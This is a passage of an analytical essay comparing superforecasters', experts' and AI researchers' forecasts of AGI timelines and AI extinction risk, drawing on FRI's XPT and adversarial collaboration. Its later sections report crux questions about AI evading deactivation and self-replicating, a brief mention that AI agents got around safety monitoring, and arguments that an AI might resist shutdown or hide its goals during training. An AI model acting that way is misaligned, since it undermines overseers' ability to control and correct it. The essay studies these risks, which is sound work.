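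Cotra based her estimate of future spending on what a company might be able to pay if it thought it could build transformative AI. She considered how much cash large technology firms held, how much they could borrow, and the share of national output that the United States had spent on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Many XPT forecasters instead started from the cost of existing models and applied a modest multiplier. They noted that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, that Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and that developers were running short of text to train on. One team reported a suspicion that recent spending had been partly for show. These were sensible observations about 2022, but they led to very low spending forecasts for 2050.

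### How have those forecasts held up?

By the time Hadshar published the comparison in July 2023, two of the superforecasters' predictions for the end of 2024 were already wrong. The research group Epoch estimated that the price of computing had fallen below their 90% range. Part of the error came from an outdated Wikipedia table, which led five of the eight forecasters on one team to predict future prices higher than those already available. Epoch's estimate for the cost of the most expensive training run was also above the superforecasters' prediction of $35 million, but it was less than a tenth of the $1 billion that Cotra expected by 2025.

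Spending growth has since been much closer to Cotra's view. Alexander credits her with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. Her figure of $1 billion for a training run is over three times what the superforecasters implied for 2050.

Cotra's largest error was about algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, and admitted that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Alexander puts the actual rate at about 200% a year, which halves the computing power needed roughly every eight months. The superforecasters' estimated halving time of 1.6 years was also too long, but closer than Cotra's 2 to 3.5 years. They deserve only some credit, because they were forecasting efficiency at classifying images, a narrow task on which Cotra would also have expected faster progress.

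Together, the superforecasters' inputs imply that the effective computing power behind the largest model, counting both hardware and algorithms, would double each year. Alexander reports growth of 10.7 times a year, which gives a factor of about 1,200 over three years, compared with 8 for doubling. The superforecasters' rates were much too low for the early years, though they are averages over longer periods, and spending can't grow this fast for decades. Because growth compounds, an early error has a large effect on the date. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's measurements into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

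That date still depends on guesses about how much computing AGI needs. It is also doubtful that the superforecasters reasoned in anything like this way. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2070. When FRI asked them directly about transformative AI by 2070, defined by extremely fast economic growth, their median answer was below 4%. Hadshar thinks the superforecasters would probably have rejected the model's assumptions.

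The model explains even less of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. The experts' computing forecasts were about ten times closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but both sets of forecasts produced similar results when FRI put them into the model. The experts still gave AGI a 45.5% chance by 2050, more than twice the superforecasters' figure. Most of that gap must have come from something other than chip prices and budgets, such as how much computing power each group thought AGI would need, or whether they thought computing power was the main obstacle.

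## How much of the gap came from who was asked and how the questions were worded?

Part of the gap may have come from FRI's decisions about how to run the forecasts rather than from arguments about AI. FRI decided what would count as AGI, whom to recruit and what to pay people for, and different choices might have produced different numbers. Comparing the results with a follow-up survey, several much larger surveys of AI researchers and the forecasts of a rival team of skilled forecasters makes it possible to check.

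### A new question and a much lower answer

Between November 2022 and February 2023, after the XPT had closed, FRI surveyed the participants again. This time it didn't pay them for accuracy, and they didn't discuss the questions in teams. Hadshar reports the results for two questions about 2070. One was about AGI, which FRI now defined as any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, or in which AI brings about an equally profound transformation. The other was about transformative AI, defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous record. Growth of 15% a year doubles output in about five years.

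| Group | People answering | AGI by 2070 | Transformative AI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 78 | 13% | 3.8% |
| All experts | 58–59 | 25% | 16% |
| Domain experts | 23 | 20% | 15% |

The 13% is hard to reconcile with the tournament, where superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. The chance should be higher by 2070, and a straight line between their answers for 2050 and 2100 puts it at about 42%. The experts' answers fell even further below their own line, which reaches about 61% in 2070. Each group therefore differed from the line through its own earlier forecasts by more than the 25 points that had separated the two groups on the Bostrom question for 2050.

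The definitions explain some of this. Bostrom could say that AGI exists as soon as one laboratory has built it, however expensive it is to run. In the follow-up survey, AI had to be cheap and able to replace people in every job, presumably including plumbing and nursing. Somebody could expect AGI by Bostrom's standard in the 2040s and by the survey's much later. But if the definitions account for the whole drop from 42% to 13%, superforecasters must have thought that, in about seven out of ten cases where Bostrom had recognised AGI by 2070, it would still not have replaced human labour or changed the world as much as that would. That is a very long delay to expect, especially since the second half of FRI's definition makes it easier to satisfy.

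The format may also have mattered, because people in the tournament gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100 together, which encourages them to spread their answers out, while the survey had a single date. The survey also reached about 50 superforecasters who had not answered the Bostrom question. The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 can't explain the drop, because it should have pushed forecasts up.

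These numbers were unstable. In the same survey, FRI also asked for the probability of growth above 15% by 2100, without calling it transformative AI. Superforecasters said 3%, all experts 10% and domain experts 5%. Each figure is lower than the same group's answer for 2070, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. If every individual had answered consistently, the medians would have been consistent too. For the same event, domain experts gave about four times the superforecasters' probability with the transformative AI label and less than twice without it.

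Changing the question greatly changed the answers of both superforecasters and experts, but superforecasters still gave the lowest figure every time. On AGI, the gap between superforecasters and all experts shrank from 25 percentage points to 12, but the experts' probability was about twice as high in both cases.

### Were the XPT's experts typical?

People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to work on its risks and to spend months in a tournament about human extinction. FRI also recruited partly through the networks of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers of the century. A panel recruited this way could predict early dates even if most AI researchers don't.

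The follow-up survey gives some support to this. The 23 AI specialists had a median of 20% for AGI by 2070, and all 59 experts together had a median of 25%, so the other 36, who worked on other risks, had a median of at least 25%. This is further evidence against knowledge of AI as the reason the experts differed from the superforecasters. A more likely explanation is a shared interest in existential risk, which is less common among ordinary AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

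AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, including in the year of the XPT. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate group of respondents answers a question about the full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to every occupation. Under both definitions, the machines only have to be feasible, not adopted. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave 2059 as the year by which high-level machine intelligence had an even chance of existing, which AI Impacts later corrected to 2060.

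| Group | Year of forecast | What had to arrive | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT experts | 2022 | Advanced AI | 2046 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Advanced AI | 2060 |
| Published AI researchers | 2022 | AI for every task | 2060 |
| Published AI researchers | 2022 | AI for every occupation | 2164 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | AI for every task | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | AI for every occupation | 2116 |

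In 2022, published researchers gave the same year for AI doing every task better than people as the XPT's superforecasters gave for advanced AI. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, the researchers gave a year more than a century later. The comparison is not quite fair, because doing every task better than people is harder than meeting the XPT's four criteria for advanced AI. If asked about those criteria, the researchers might have given a year between those of the XPT's two groups. But nothing in their answers suggests that AI expertise in general led to the XPT experts' early dates.

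The 2023 figures come from 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared their answers with those of the year before. The date for tasks had moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is puzzling, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but suggest several possibilities. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through examples may have made automation seem harder. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when asked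 about occupations, or assumed that an occupation would count as automated only once employers had installed the machines. Any of these could also have lowered the answers to FRI's follow-up question, because it defined AGI by what AI could do to human labour.

Grace and colleagues also found that the question format affected people's forecasts. Half of their respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away. The other half gave years for fixed probabilities, and their median was 17 years away. The XPT used the first format for the Bostrom question and the second for advanced AI. The superforecasters' medians were about 55 years away on the Bostrom question and 38 on advanced AI, and the experts' were about 33 and 24. So the later dates on the Bostrom question may partly reflect its format, and not only a belief that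 Bostrom would be hard to convince. But the format can't explain the gap between the groups, because both answered both kinds of question and their dates shifted by similar proportions.

Because so much depends on wording, it makes sense to combine the two versions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* did this and got a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That leaves a late tail of 80% after 2048 and 20% after 2103. The XPT's superforecasters had late tails of 79.5% after 2050 and 25.2% after 2100. The two groups were forecasting different events, and the close match is partly luck, but AI researchers could sound as skeptical as superforecasters even after ChatGPT's release.

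The researchers' combined forecast is less reliable for very late dates than in the middle of its range. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each set, using a type of curve that always eventually reaches 100%, and then averaged the curves. It entered "never" as 100 million years. The method therefore can't cleanly separate people who expect AI very late from people who think it is impossible.

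Surveys of published researchers have their own selection problem, since only 15% of those whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey. If they also expect AI later, the field as a whole expects it later than the survey found. AI Impacts had kept its invitations vague and offered $50 to reduce this bias, and its checks found no sign of a large one. Among those who responded, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the rest, a difference nearly as large as the 14-year gap between the XPT's superforecasters and experts on advanced AI.

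AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But the writer Benjamin Todd notes that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In the 2023 survey it was about 2050. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

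Published researchers are more representative of the field than the XPT's experts, but that doesn't make them more accurate. Grace and colleagues say their respondents have no known skill at forecasting.

### Skilled forecasters who expected AGI soon

The XPT's superforecasters also differed from some other good forecasters. In January 2023 the Samotsvety team, which has an excellent record in forecasting competitions, expected AGI much sooner. Hadshar reports that the team defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human who ranks in the top 5% and can consult specialists.

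| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Late tail after 2050 | Late tail after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, hard Turing test | 31% | 63% | 81% | 37% | 19% |
| XPT superforecasters, Bostrom question | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 79.5% | 25.2% |

80,000 Hours gives Samotsvety's figure for 2030 as about 28%, which makes no practical difference. The two groups' forecasts differed greatly for 2030 and 2050 but were close for 2100. If AGI has not arrived by 2050, Samotsvety's numbers imply a 49% chance that it arrives by 2100, compared with 68% for the superforecasters. Samotsvety's forecast resembles the invented forecaster Ben's. Ben expects AI fairly soon but would seriously doubt its arrival if it didn't come by then.

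Even a hard Turing test may be an easier standard to meet than convincing Bostrom. However, Samotsvety made another forecast in 2022 using almost the same definition as FRI's follow-up survey, based on cheap AI that can replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. Eleven members gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. A straight line between those answers gives about 52% by 2070, four times the superforecasters' 13%. Wording can't explain much of that gap. Neither can forecasting skill, since both groups were highly skilled and a few of Samotsvety's members were themselves superforecasters.

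They did differ in their interest in AI. Some of Samotsvety's members joined through social connections, and several had been closely involved in effective altruism. Most had at least skimmed a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI might seek power over people, and the team had discussed it section by section over several weeks. About five had some AI expertise. Eli Lifland, one of the founders, went on to forecast AI professionally at the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues there predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

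Earlier involvement in effective altruism doesn't seem to have been the main reason for Samotsvety's early dates. In its 2022 forecast, the team also reported results for the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before they joined. They gave probabilities of 26% within 20 years and 77% by 2100, close to the whole team's 32% and 73%. This evidence is limited, because five people are very few and they had joined a team whose other members cared about AI and had discussed it with them. Time spent thinking about AI may have been the main reason, but we can't tell from these numbers whether studying AI persuaded people that it would come soon, or whether people who already found this plausible were more willing to study it.

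### Did the payments hold forecasts near the middle?

For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which paid people for predicting other participants' median forecast. Suppose Gita thinks that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. She believes there is a 70% chance that the other participants' median will be 20%, and a 30% chance that it will be 40%. If the penalty is the square of her error, her best answer is the average of what she expects:

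0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% = 26%

Her expected penalty, in squared percentage points, is 84 if she says 26% and 280 if she says what she believes.

If everybody reasons like Gita, high and low estimates both move toward the middle, but the median doesn't necessarily change. So reciprocal scoring doesn't by itself explain why the superforecasters' median was so late.

Paying forecasters to match one another's answers could shift the median if they misjudged one another. If every superforecaster privately believed 35% but expected the rest to say 20%, they would all answer about 20% and be paid well for it, so the results would not reveal the mistake. Superforecasters' reputation for caution makes this possible.

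The unpaid survey provides a rough check on whether the payments held down superforecasters' answers, because it repeated a tournament question about whether world output would grow more than 15% in any year by 2100. If the payments had that effect, the answers should have risen without them, but the superforecasters' median only went from 2.75% to 3%. Some people may have repeated their earlier forecast, and the question isn't about AGI, but the result gives no sign of a large hidden disagreement.

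The experts' figures changed much more. Among those who took the survey, the tournament median was 16.9% for all experts (ten people) and 25% for domain experts (five people). In the survey, the median was 10% for all experts (58 people) and 5% for the domain experts among them (23 people). Many more people answered the survey, so the most likely explanation is that the few experts who forecast on this question in the tournament had unusually high expectations, which contributed to the size of the original gap.

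### Does the pattern hold outside the XPT?

As in the XPT, experts gave a higher probability than superforecasters in a later comparison where both groups considered the same event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI might soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. These experts specialise in AI forecasting, so they too had chosen to work on the subject.

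Interest in AI's long-term future predicts a group's AGI dates better than forecasting skill or technical expertise does. Among the groups that FRI recruited in 2022, superforecasters gave later dates than AI experts, but that pattern doesn't hold generally. Samotsvety's skilled forecasters expected AGI early, and most published AI researchers in 2022 gave dates as late as the superforecasters' or later. Metaculus also had early dates, and 80,000 Hours suspects that people unusually interested in AI make most of its AGI forecasts. The XPT compared experts who mostly had that interest with superforecasters who mostly didn't, so its results can't show what forecasting skill alone implies about the chance that transformative AI arrives late.

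## What did the 2023 adversarial collaboration find about the disagreement over AI risk?

The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about the danger of AI as well as its arrival date. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In April and May 2023 FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, to find out why such forecasts differ. After eight weeks the two sides still disagreed widely. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were about 400 years apart.

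### How much of the risk gap comes from timelines?

Hadshar gives the XPT's forecasts for extinction, which includes any fall in the human population below 5,000, and for catastrophe, which means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| AI causes | Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
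| Extinction | Domain experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | Domain experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by then is nearly six times as high. Many more people answered these questions than the ones about AGI, so this gap is better established.

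AI that arrives late has less time to do harm before 2100, so the superforecasters' low numbers could simply follow from their late dates. The follow-up survey makes it possible to check, because FRI asked how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Write U for extinction by 2100 and A for AGI by 2070:

P(U) = P(A) × P(U given A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(U given no A)

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
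|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, overall | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given no AGI by 2070 (calculated) | 0.11% | 1% |

The overall figures are lower than in the previous table because they cover only the people who answered the survey.

If the superforecasters had shared the experts' 20% probability of AGI by 2070 and kept their other opinions, their extinction forecast would have risen from 0.225% to about 0.29%, closing only 4% of the gap between the groups. If the experts had instead adopted the superforecasters' 13%, their forecast would have fallen from 2% to 1.65%, closing about 20% of the gap. Even if the superforecasters had been certain of AGI by 2070, they would have put the risk of extinction at 1%, half the experts' overall forecast, although the experts thought AGI by 2070 unlikely.

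These calculations are rough because they combine medians. The survey also asked about extinction without naming a cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had put extinction from all causes at 1%, so some of their 1% in the survey may include the risk from nuclear war or disease. If so, AGI's arrival date affects their forecast even less.

However, superforecasters also seem to have expected a much longer delay than the experts did between the arrival of AGI and any harm it might do. If AGI arrives by 2070, superforecasters thought the chance of extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts' estimate rose only from 6% to 7%. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters' for 2100, but only a little over twice theirs for 2200.

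### Eight weeks of discussion

Some readers of the XPT's results suspected that the superforecasters had not properly considered the case for worrying about AI, or that the tournament lacked the experts best able to make that case. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), FRI designed the new study partly to test these suspicions.

FRI recruited 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement.

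Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

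The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The skeptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The starting estimates differed by a factor of 250, compared with about eight for extinction in the XPT. FRI chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the study can help explain the disagreement but doesn't measure how far apart experts and superforecasters usually are.

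Estimates changed little, and much of the change had little to do with the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

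The two sides disagreed about disasters that leave many survivors, as well as about "existential catastrophe". FRI asked them for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, to check whether their disagreement was only a technical one about whether a few people in remote places would survive. The median was 32% among the concerned participants and 1% among the skeptics.

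Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- The two sides had not engaged enough or did not understand each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer term.
- They had different views of the world, which went beyond AI.

The study gives moderate evidence against the first explanation. At the end, participants named the three best arguments on each side, and their descriptions of their opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents wrote themselves. But as a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the skeptics left out one of the concerned participants' important arguments, that human survival would require many things to go right.

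Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars said such a project had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often test their theories by running new studies together, whereas FRI's participants, who were arguing about 2100, could only exchange reasons.

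### How FRI scored a crux

To test the second explanation, FRI looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each and four that they worked on for about an hour each.

A useful crux has to be uncertain as well as important. Almost everybody would worry more if AI killed a million people in 2028, but someone who is sure this won't happen expects to learn little by waiting. FRI therefore calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast. It measured improvement with a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

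Write C for a "yes" to the crux and U for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. With logarithms to base 10:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

D(p, q) is the average gain in score from saying p instead of q when p is the right probability.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if that happens she will raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't happen, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. The calculation is then:

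- value of a yes: D(28%, 20%) = 0.0080
- value of a no: D(15.7%, 20%) = 0.0027
- value of information: 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = about 0.0045

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217 for Alice, so the question provides about 2% of the maximum possible value. That is a good score by the study's standards, similar to those of the concerned group's best questions.

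The table shows the median answers to some of the questions. In each pair of risks, the first applies if the answer is yes and the second if it is no.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
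| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

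Of the questions about 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would not change their view at all if the safety researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trusted as a sign that new evidence had appeared, rather than simply deferring to their peers.

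In each group, the median person would have gained no information about AI risk from learning whether economic growth would speed up or whether the US would pass a law requiring developers to test AI systems before release.

### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

FRI also paired each skeptic with each concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how much the answer to each question would reduce their disagreement. The question that would reduce it most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

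Blake and Yael (both aliases) were the pair in the middle of the ranking on this question:

| | Blake, skeptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

FRI combined their two probabilities of a yes into one, about 22%. Their expected gap after learning the answer is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On FRI's logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%.

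A yes answer would move Blake and Yael further apart. They expect to converge only because a no answer is more likely, and a no would make Yael a little less worried but hardly change Blake's view.

The skeptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. During the project, for example, one skeptic thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward, and realised that the forecast was probably already too low.

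People on the same side could also interpret an answer in opposite ways. Ume, a concerned participant, put the risk at 60% but would have cut it to 3% if METR found the dangerous abilities. Ume reasoned that a hostile AI would be foolish to reveal them in a test, so an AI that did reveal them was probably safe.

The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. FRI didn't ask how people would react to several surprising answers together, which could change their minds much more. It may also have missed better questions. But the study gives little evidence that the two sides mainly disagreed about the next few years.

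The individual rankings are less reliable. When FRI resampled its small groups to see how much the rankings depended on chance, only a few questions stayed clearly near the top. Some answers also changed when people thought for longer. One question asked how the risk would change after two AI disasters, the second much deadlier or costlier than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than their original estimate.

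### How the cruxes stand in 2026

Most of the questions will stay open until 2030. So far, the one most likely to resolve yes is whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The skeptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did, but neither group expected it to change their view of the risk much. AI has also become far better at programming, but FRI found that questions about programming had little value of information too.

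The evidence on dangerous behavior is less clear. Developers have reported AI agents that got around safety monitoring, which is relevant to the METR question, but this is well short of an AI that can copy itself, obtain resources and survive attempts to shut it down. AI has not killed thousands of people, a scenario included in several of the questions. Governments have not agreed to pause AI research, and investors have not abandoned it. Either event would have slightly reassured the skeptics. AI has advanced most obviously in areas that both sides considered poor guides to the danger.

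### Powerful AI by 2100, but human control until 2450

The long-term forecasts revealed more about the disagreement. FRI defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and a panel of economists would decide when it had arrived. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

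FRI then asked when, if ever, AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". This required AI to have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said it would never happen. With so few answers, 2450 isn't a precise estimate, but the skeptics clearly expected a very long interval between the arrival of powerful AI and its displacement of humans.

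Their late tail therefore depends on the event:

| Event | Date | Skeptics' late tail | Concerned group's late tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists | 2100 | 10% | 12% |
| Powerful AI exists and is in wide use | 2100 | about 30% | about 16% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year | 2070 | 98% | 57% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force | 2100 | more than 50% | less than 50% |

The second row is the sum of the median chance that nobody develops powerful AI and the median chance that somebody develops it but people don't use it widely, which was 20.4% for skeptics and 4% for the concerned group. The last row follows from the median dates.

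The same skeptic could put the probability of late AI at either 10% or more than 50%, depending on how the question was asked. Asked when powerful AI would exist, the skeptics gave a slightly lower probability of a late arrival than the people who feared AI most.

The skeptics gave several reasons for the long interval. The last 5% of tasks might include some very important ones, as with self-driving cars, whose final difficulties took years to solve. Power over the physical world might require robots, which could develop more slowly than mental abilities. Powerful AI might also remain a tool, or humans and AI might merge so gradually that nobody could say which was in charge. The concerned group replied that AI could act through people and computer networks without robots, and that AI able to do research would speed up its own development.

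These reasons make a delay of decades easy to believe, but they are weaker support for a delay of more than three centuries. Rosenberg and colleagues list the interval as a topic for further research.

The two sides' forecasts of economic growth differed widely. The median probability they gave to growth above 15% in some year by 2070 was 43% among the concerned participants and 2% among the skeptics, and every concerned participant gave a higher probability than every skeptic. Participants on both sides also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some thought it would suggest that people had learned to control very capable AI, while others thought it would suggest that AI was becoming capable enough to be dangerous.

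### Would powerful AI want to harm people?

Once powerful AI exists, the risk also depends on what it tries to do. Many concerned participants relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. An AI could then threaten people without hating them, because they might switch it off or because it wanted the resources they need to live. Some added that an AI could behave well in training and pursue a different goal in a new situation.

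Skeptics accepted that this was possible but saw no good reason to think it likely. An AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a few would require killing everyone. Violence and deception are risky and use up resources, so an AI might often do better by cooperating. Skeptics also expected AI trained on human writing and human goals to absorb some human values.

The wide range of goals an AI could have is not very reassuring, because instrumental convergence is supposed to give an AI a use for more resources under most of them. But an AI with a use for more resources would not necessarily exterminate people to get them. The median forecast of the probability that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among skeptics, one of the widest differences in the study.

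Over a thousand years the two sides came much closer. FRI asked about a broader set of harms, which included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 out of 10 in the median country. (It had recently been about 5.7.)

| When one of these harms first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
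| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the study's headline figures, a 40% chance of severe harm according to the concerned group and 30% according to the skeptics. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, so the two groups may agree even more closely.

The two groups disagreed more about when the harm would come. If humanity reaches 2100 without any of these harms, the concerned group's figures imply only about a 6% chance of one later (4 divided by 65), compared with about 35% for the skeptics (32 divided by 92.4). Concerned participants mostly expected the matter to be settled this century, whereas the skeptics placed much of the danger after 2100 and did not necessarily think AI would be safe if it arrived late.

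Nobody has shown skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, and the two sides may have been imagining different harms. Still, the skeptics did not dismiss the problem, and one called a 1% risk high. In the XPT, too, when FRI asked superforecasters and experts to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

### Different views of what normally happens

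Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups disagreed about more than AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and new technologies tend to take longer to spread than their inventors expect. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out soon after humans reached new continents. On this view, if a more intelligent species usually displaces less intelligent ones, it would be surprising for people to survive alongside AI much more capable than themselves.

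Both sides used precedents, and evidence about a precedent could change a forecast. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than they had thought. But facts about mammals or past inventions cannot settle which comparison fits AI better.

The starting point also affects how people combine the steps in an argument. Suppose an outcome requires five independent things to happen, each with a 60% chance. The probability of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Skeptics tended to list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, which in this example gives an 8% risk. Some concerned participants listed what would have to go right for humanity to survive, which gives a 92% risk. Both estimates are too extreme if each step makes the others more likely. An AI capable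 of one dangerous step could probably take others, and a society that handles one danger well may handle the next well too.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which summarises an interview with Karger, adds that the two sides disagreed about whether people could coordinate and regulate AI. Skeptics also thought the world was more resilient to catastrophe than the other side did. This helps explain how they could expect powerful AI this century and still consider extinction very unlikely.

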